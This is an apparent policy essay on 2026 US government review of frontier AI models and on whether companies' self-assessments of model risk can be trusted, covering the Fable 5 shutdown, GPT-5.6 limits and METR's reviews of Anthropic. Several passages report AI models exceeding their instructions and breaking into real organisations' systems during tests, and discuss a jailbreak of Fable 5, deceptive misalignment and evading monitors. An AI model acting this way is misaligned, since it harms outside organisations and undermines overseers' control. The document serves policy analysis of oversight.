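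The order also denies that it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

President Biden's revoked order had required companies to hand over the results of their own tests. Under the new order, officials can test the model themselves, so they don't have to rely on the company's account. But a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen isn't covered unless it is also good at hacking. The 30 days are counted back from a release to partners, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff has no deadline for offering access.

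### What happens after the 30 days

Under the order, the government would see models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and the order sets no date for anyone else. Many reports said instead that the government would see models up to 30 days before the public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), for example, summarised the order as asking companies to share previews before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) corrects this reading.

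Outside customers were using Claude Mythos Preview by 26 March. If the framework had existed then and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have had the model by 24 February, 105 days before the public got a model of that class on 9 June.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have a model to themselves. Just Security notes that the government and a developer could agree never to release it more widely. That might be right for a dangerous model, but the public wouldn't know when to expect an explanation.

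### Why the draft's 90 days became 30

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) says the cancellation reportedly followed phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. They objected most loudly that the review would slow American companies in their race with China. They also feared that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice. Trump signed the version with the shorter period 12 days later.

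No published evidence suggests that officials chose 30 days because testing takes that long. OpenAI later needed 25 days to settle whether Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold, even with its own staff and full knowledge of the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short to identify a model's risks. A longer review would have delayed repairs, since trusted partners can't begin them until they have the model. Officials could avoid some of that delay by letting a few defenders start while the tests continue.

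### How Anthropic's models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though he cited export laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic couldn't check its users'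 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's reasons came out through other channels. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

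Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

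Later tests supported Anthropic on the technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had the most to lose, but it named the models and had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

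The government eased its controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had also assessed the risk that the model would fall into the wrong hands. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

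By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His use of "approve" was odd, because the government had denied four weeks earlier that it was creating a preclearance requirement.

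The legal basis remains uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether an AI company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and gets an answer. The model's weights, the clearest case of controlled technology, never leave the company's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to this kind of remote use, which suggests many lawmakers doubted the existing law covered it.

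### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. The company showed the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and gave officials the partners' names. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called this "bad news".

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the largest version did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. OpenAI did not give the government's reason for the request. It said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders, among others.

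Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The restricted period had lasted 12 days.

### A framework that the public can't read

Neither case came under the framework, because officials did not finish writing it until the start of August. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

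By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was demanding that the framework be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed the next day that the White House still hadn't released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers. It is unconfirmed whether the White House had published it by December.

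### Whether "voluntary" still means voluntary

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had argued when Trump signed the order that it really created an involuntary licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, he concluded that events had proved him right. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

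The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion. It argued that no single step had created a licensing system but that the steps together had, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. It objected that a president could impose such restrictions without published rules or authority from Congress.

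Tillipman thinks the pressure comes mainly from government contracts. After a contract dispute earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but other AI companies had seen the risk of a dispute with such a large customer. An agency could first give bidders extra credit for taking part in the model reviews, and later make participation a condition of the contract. Tillipman points to FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services, which began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to the government. A software firm with a federal contract could also pass the condition on to the AI company whose model it uses.

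Just Security describes a bargain between the administration and the largest companies. The White House gains influence over who gets powerful models, and the companies gain official status as trusted partners and help write rules that smaller competitors must follow. This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the order in June, but not how Anthropic was treated ten days later, unless the administration also wanted to show what happens to companies that refuse requests.

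These accounts differ over where the pressure comes from, but all rely heavily on events from before August, which show how the administration behaves when it has no finished rules. Published rules could make its behaviour more predictable, but if the rules are secret, outsiders have to guess from each new case.

### What officials can do with early notice

A government can receive information that would be reckless to publish. During a review, the NSA can test whether a model can attack real equipment, keep the attack secret, and use the findings to decide whom to warn. If the model can take over a common type of pump controller, for instance, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could tell water utilities to disconnect that controller from the internet without naming the model or describing the attack. The warning would reach people an AI company has no way to contact.

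The order directs the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws, prevents duplicated work and helps distribute fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

A common benchmark could also make warnings easier to compare, because OpenAI's "Critical" rating may have no equivalent in another company's framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says a workable mandatory system would need the benchmark, and calls it a stronger basis than Biden's order.

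But the order doesn't require anyone to warn a hospital after a worrying test. The clearinghouse handles flaws in software, not reports about what a new model can do. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year.

### What the secrecy hides

If the NSA published its test questions, companies could train their models on the answers, and attackers could study the methods. Tillipman accepts this reason for secret tests but objects to keeping the standard secret too. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its ways of assessing products classified. OpenAI's public definition of Critical describes a cyber threshold in two sentences without helping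 anybody attack a computer, and the NSA could publish a similar definition.

The test results are also kept from the public. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, some on unreleased models. A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while they implemented the order. If the NSA decides that a model is covered, a hospital or a foreign government may never find out unless the company is allowed to disclose it and chooses to.

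Outsiders also cannot see how officials choose the trusted partners. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August, with no published criteria. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical case in which an administration gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. Nothing in the order's text would prevent this or make it public.

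The same discretion lets officials favour one company over another. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the action against Anthropic and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. But eleven days after Rozenshtein's article, the government limited GPT-5.6 too. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a legal order, which could reflect hostility toward Anthropic or only that OpenAI agreed. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asked who would decide when access could resume, by what criteria, and whether other developers would get the same order. A public standard would have settled most of these questions in advance.

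Axios reported that the loss of the two Anthropic models had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans shouldn't read the episode as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. But a ban on foreign nationals applies equally to British cyber defenders and hostile spies. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework also stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Americans would also lose a source of independent evidence about models, because the UK's AI Security Institute produced the best such evidence about Mythos Preview.

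Finally, the government may want the dangerous ability for itself. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA, which decides how dangerous a model is, may also have a use for its dangerous abilities, because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. If it finds a flaw while testing a new model, it can have the flaw repaired or keep it secret for espionage. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during its early access, but the public can't see those limits, and the order doesn't require anyone to report flaws found during a test. None of this shows that the NSA has kept any flaws secret.

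### How a review can discourage testing

If reporting a danger can cost a company its launch, the company has a reason to test less, report later or describe the result more mildly. Suppose that a model will earn *r* dollars a day and that officials will delay it by *d* days if the company reports a danger. Staying silent carries a cost too, *H*, which is what the company expects to lose later through lawsuits, penalties and lost customers. A company that cares only about money will report if

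*H* > *r* × *d*.

If a model would earn $10 million a day and *H* is $150 million, the company reports when it expects a 12-day delay like GPT-5.6's, which would cost $120 million. It stays silent if it expects a 19-day delay like Fable 5's, because that would cost $190 million. It may then prefer not to run the test, because a hidden bad result would look worse in court than no result. The company's calculation leaves out harm to the public unless someone makes the company pay for it.

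Silence saves the company less if officials are likely to learn of the danger anyway. If there is a 50% chance that someone else finds it and the delay follows regardless, silence saves only half of the $190 million on average, and the company would do better to report.

GPT-5.6 is the closest real example of the problem. OpenAI showed officials what the model could do and lost its planned open launch, even though the model was below OpenAI's own Critical threshold. Another company might conclude that it should show officials less, or show them nothing until just before a launch, when a delay would be more awkward for everybody.

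Fable 5 is less direct evidence, since Anthropic hadn't reported the jailbreak. But CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, points out that the US and UK governments had both reviewed the model before its release, and this didn't protect it. The case may also affect people who test other companies' models. A researcher who wants a jailbreak fixed may hesitate to report it if the report could take a product away from millions of users. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to harm it, but the next report could come from a rival that might welcome the product's removal. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government will now be able to switch off a model whenever anyone finds a weakness in it.

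However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had gone silent. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra less than a month after officials cleared GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published its Risk Report on two unreleased models the same summer. Both companies had reasons to speak. A company that volunteers a delay keeps more control over it than one that waits for a letter, and Tillipman expects participation in the reviews to help companies win contracts.

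These examples can't show how strong the deterrent is, because there is no public record of tests that were never run. They also come from two prominent companies that already had government testers involved. A smaller developer that has never dealt with CAISI might respond differently.

### Protecting reports without promising a release

One remedy is legal protection for companies that report a danger promptly and in good faith. In US aviation, for example, pilots who quickly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. For AI, the law could bar agencies from using a good-faith report to fine the company or exclude it from contracts. The law couldn't guarantee that the model would go on sale, since an unsafe model should stay off the market however honest its maker has been. Companies would therefore no longer have to fear punishment for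 reporting, but a delayed release would still cost them money.

Mandatory reporting encourages disclosure by making it riskier for companies to stay silent. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their tests, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about internal deployment. Without investigators, a company might obey a reporting law by learning as little as possible about its models. A duty to test would prevent this more directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for such a duty two days before Lutnick's letter. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research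 risks. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favouritism.

De Mooy proposes limiting the delay with a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Each review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a further delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named law. The company would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority. In the example above, a firm 12-day limit would make reporting worthwhile.

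Under this proposal, a slow or understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline. Officials might also restrict models out of caution as the deadline approached. Both problems would be smaller if testing began earlier, while the company was still building its safeguards, and if the agency had enough staff to finish on time. De Mooy would also require yearly public figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, along with prompt notice of any restriction.

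Tillipman would have CAISI publish a common method and approve independent testers, while the NSA would supply classified information about threats in a confidential annex. Companies could then see the standard, and the NSA, which knows most about attacks, would no longer control the whole decision. CAISI would need more money and a firmer legal basis, which only Congress can provide.

Several bills cover parts of this:

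- The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. Its threshold is again 10²⁶ training operations, and De Mooy warns that cheap additional training can make a model more dangerous without taking it over the line.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.
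- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

The Center for American Progress describes two others, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a wider system. The Center wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to overturn the decision. Under rules like these, Lutnick would have had to state his reasons in June, and Anthropic could have asked a judge to compare Fable 5's answers with those of the weaker models still on sale.

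## 2025–2026: Whether outsiders can trust a company's verdict on its own model

Legal protection for companies that report a danger helps only if their reports are accurate. A company usually decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold, an arrangement known as self-certification. Critics object that the company controls every step of that decision and has a stake in the result.

### Five decisions by one company

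A company that certifies its own model sets the threshold, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets unclear results. It then decides what to publish, and it can revise the threshold before its next model.

Anthropic has redefined its automated-research threshold and, as its August 2026 Risk Report notes, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had also dropped its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That is a fair point because definitions in this field go out of date quickly, but outsiders can't rely much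 on a promise that the company can rewrite when keeping it becomes burdensome.

The verdict can be wrong even if the company is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of the five decisions has an 80% chance of leaving the danger visible to outsiders. If the decisions are independent, outsiders will learn of the danger only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Understating a danger and overstating it

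A company may understate its model's dangers to avoid delaying the release or paying for safeguards. It may overstate them to attract attention, make the model look more advanced than a competitor's, or encourage rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow.

A company has probably understated a danger if another team gets much higher scores from the same model, if its logs contain incidents that its summary left out, or if it expresses more concern in its private assessment than in its public one. It has probably overstated a danger if independent testers with the same access can't reproduce the result, or if weaker models already on sale can do the same thing. The UK government's independent tests supported the claims about Claude Mythos Preview's exploits, but independent support was weaker for the claims about the severity of the flaws it found.

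Outsiders can catch overstatement more easily than understatement, because a company that advertises a dangerous model usually wants to sell it eventually, and then outsiders can try it. If a company understates the danger of a model it never releases, outsiders can't try the model and have no reason to ask about it.

An error in a company's account doesn't show whether the company meant to mislead. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some tests with internet access. In August, the company noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company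 then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The original count was too low, apparently because the company had searched quickly.

Anthropic also had trouble interpreting the incidents. In a letter to Congress, it blamed the misconfigured tests and said the break-ins were not evidence that its models had misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and in its September assessment it judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

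### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

A company can also avoid giving a verdict. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* noted that companies had promised the Biden White House they would publish reports for all significant new public models. The promise did not clearly require a report on launch day, so Google may have kept it. But for weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested a model that the public was already using.

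Google told TechCrunch that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model. Both answers may have been reasonable, since companies do try out early versions and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. But each company defined the label, "experimental" or "not frontier", that it used to excuse itself from reporting.

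A system card published on time doesn't necessarily show whether outsiders can trust the company's verdict. The publication Transformer quoted an independent analyst who had read the biology results for OpenAI's o1-preview and couldn't tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

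### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the allegation as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving users, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before launch.

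OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

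The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the launch. Calvin thought the rule was clear. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and none has been confirmed.

OpenAI wrote the rule, found it ambiguous, and chose the reading that let the launch go ahead, though that may be what the framework's drafters intended. It then relied on its own indirect tests to show that the model met the remaining condition. SB 53 did little to change this. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A company can make its plan harder to violate by writing it vaguely.

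Sam Altman slightly overstated the rating at the same launch. He posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026), but OpenAI had given it that rating only as a precaution. Anyone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had confirmed that the model reached High.

The critics spoke up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Thirteen days later, OpenAI issued its notice that Astra might be Critical. The episode shows that outsiders can raise a reasonable suspicion from an accident alone, though by then the harm has happened. The notice doesn't prove that Calvin was right about the model in the break-in.

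### Results before and after safeguards

A company can give an accurate test result and still mislead people if it doesn't say which version of the model it tested. Before adding safeguards, a company may have a version that answers nearly any request. The public version refuses dangerous requests and often has filters that block others. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report results for both versions. The paper came from FAR.AI, the nonprofit Adam Gleave runs.

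Testing a model without its safeguards gives an estimate of what someone could do after stealing it or getting around its restrictions, while testing it with them gives an estimate of what an ordinary user could do. If a company reports only that its model refuses dangerous questions, readers don't learn how bad a theft would be. Reporting only that the model lacks dangerous knowledge doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold for a more capable successor.

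In early 2025, few companies reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for its o1 model. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but hadn't reported how often those versions refused or how well its safeguards worked. Meta had published only one sentence about its CBRN weapons tests on Llama 3.1, saying that it had detected no meaningful help to attackers.

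The FAR.AI team demonstrated the idea on four models. Because it had no access to versions without safeguards, it gave the models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The models almost never refused to answer, so their scores gave a minimum estimate of what they knew. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests an attacker might make, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

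| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same amount of knowledge, so a test of knowledge alone would have rated them equally dangerous. Testing only refusals would have given o1 and Gemini the same danger rating, even though Gemini had much less knowledge.

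These models are long out of date, and the test was rough even then. Answering chemistry questions is far from making a weapon, and with only 39 requests, a rate of 10–15% means four to six answers. The verdicts also depended on limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which Bowen and colleagues called arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). With a knowledge limit of 80%, all four models would have been acceptable to deploy, though GPT-4o would still have needed better safeguards before a more capable successor.

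Bowen and colleagues considered the objection that one good argument for safety is enough, so a company that shows its model lacks a dangerous ability needn't also test its refusals. They replied that evaluations should help people prepare for the next model as well as approve the current one. They accepted that a version made without safeguards for testing could be stolen, and proposed strict limits on access to it. They admitted that their method doesn't address misalignment, since a deceptive model could do well on both tests.

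The distinction matters most for an unreleased model, because a thief may get the version without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of which thresholds a model has crossed. They wanted companies to give government institutes the detailed results and access to the unrestricted model, so that officials could check the results.

### What METR read and the public could not

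METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best available evidence on self-certification, because the reviewers could compare Anthropic's conclusions with material the public couldn't see. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

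The next review was less favourable. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey about how staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) judged that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The Risk Report also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

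The sample size matters more than the missing answer. Suppose 16 people receive a survey, 15 answer "no" and one leaves the question blank. Reporting 16 noes instead of 15 barely changes the result. But even if all 15 are right about their own work, getting 15 noes would not be very surprising if as many as 18% of the whole staff would have answered "yes".

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

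METR's review of 20 October 2026 covered a more serious subject, the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's August report assessed that risk as of July, and the most capable model it covered was the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if the company was wrong about the models' goals.

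Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, including material removed from the public version, but did not inspect the company's systems or repeat its tests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small corrections but did not change METR's conclusions.

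The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. So if the next model is much better at acting without being noticed, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer apply, even if Anthropic's training and monitoring are as good as before.

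They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a more basic criticism than saying that the company left something out, because a reassuring report is weak evidence of safety if the methods behind it would often miss a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment reports low risk for 90% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones. A "low" result would then reduce the chance of dangerous misalignment only to about 16%.

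Finally, examples in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful public reader could have noticed gaps in the argument but had no way to know that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since an intruder or a model could use examples of what a monitor missed to evade it. The company could still have told the public that the examples were unfavourable without describing them.

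A similar gap appeared in Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In its public report, Anthropic said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is its threshold. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

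The public statement accurately described Anthropic's central estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR had much better access for that work, which it published on 5 November. It could report its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry in a close race, but the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, especially since METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible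 interpretations.

### Who can check a company, and what they may publish

An outside check is useful to the public only if the checker can see enough to judge the model, can disagree with the company without serious harm to itself, and can tell people what it found.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes without safeguards | Government body that depends on companies' cooperation | Published its findings on the Mythos models itself |
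| CAISI, the US testing office | Models, some of them unreleased | Government body under political control | Officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing |
| METR, review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal report | Nonprofit with social ties to AI companies | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR, team inside Anthropic | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk team | The same ties, with access that Anthropic can withdraw | No veto on risk analysis, but Anthropic can redact private information |
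| Licensed auditor under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Would depend on the final law | Would hold a federal licence | Would depend on the final law |

A government institute can publish findings that a company would rather not announce. On 4 August 2026, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside another independent report. Anthropic could argue about what the behaviour meant, but it could not decide whether the public heard about it. The American institute has similar technical access, but a government can stop its own testers from publishing as easily as a company can stop a contractor.

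Contracted evaluators may see more than a government does. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company computers and desks in its offices, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of METR's risk analysis. It can still remove private information, but METR may tell readers when this happens and whether the missing material was important to a finding. METR had a similar arrangement for its earlier report on four companies, which approved the private evidence it could publish but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

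Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares office space with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. METR also has too few people, and any authority it has at Anthropic depends on the company's continued permission, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

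Gyges is right about authority. METR's record on independence is better than its social ties would suggest. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in one year, the second time while Anthropic still held a veto. But both times METR also agreed that the overall risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

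Auditors would have a more formal role, checking a company against a written standard. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have asked before the launch whether OpenAI's framework required the extra safeguards. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing the risk of people losing control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too imprecise to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it.

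Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then learn which safeguards work, even though legal and social barriers make it hard for them to exchange details privately. Outside scientists could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators were too friendly to the companies. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how far even a well-placed evaluator may fall short of this openness.

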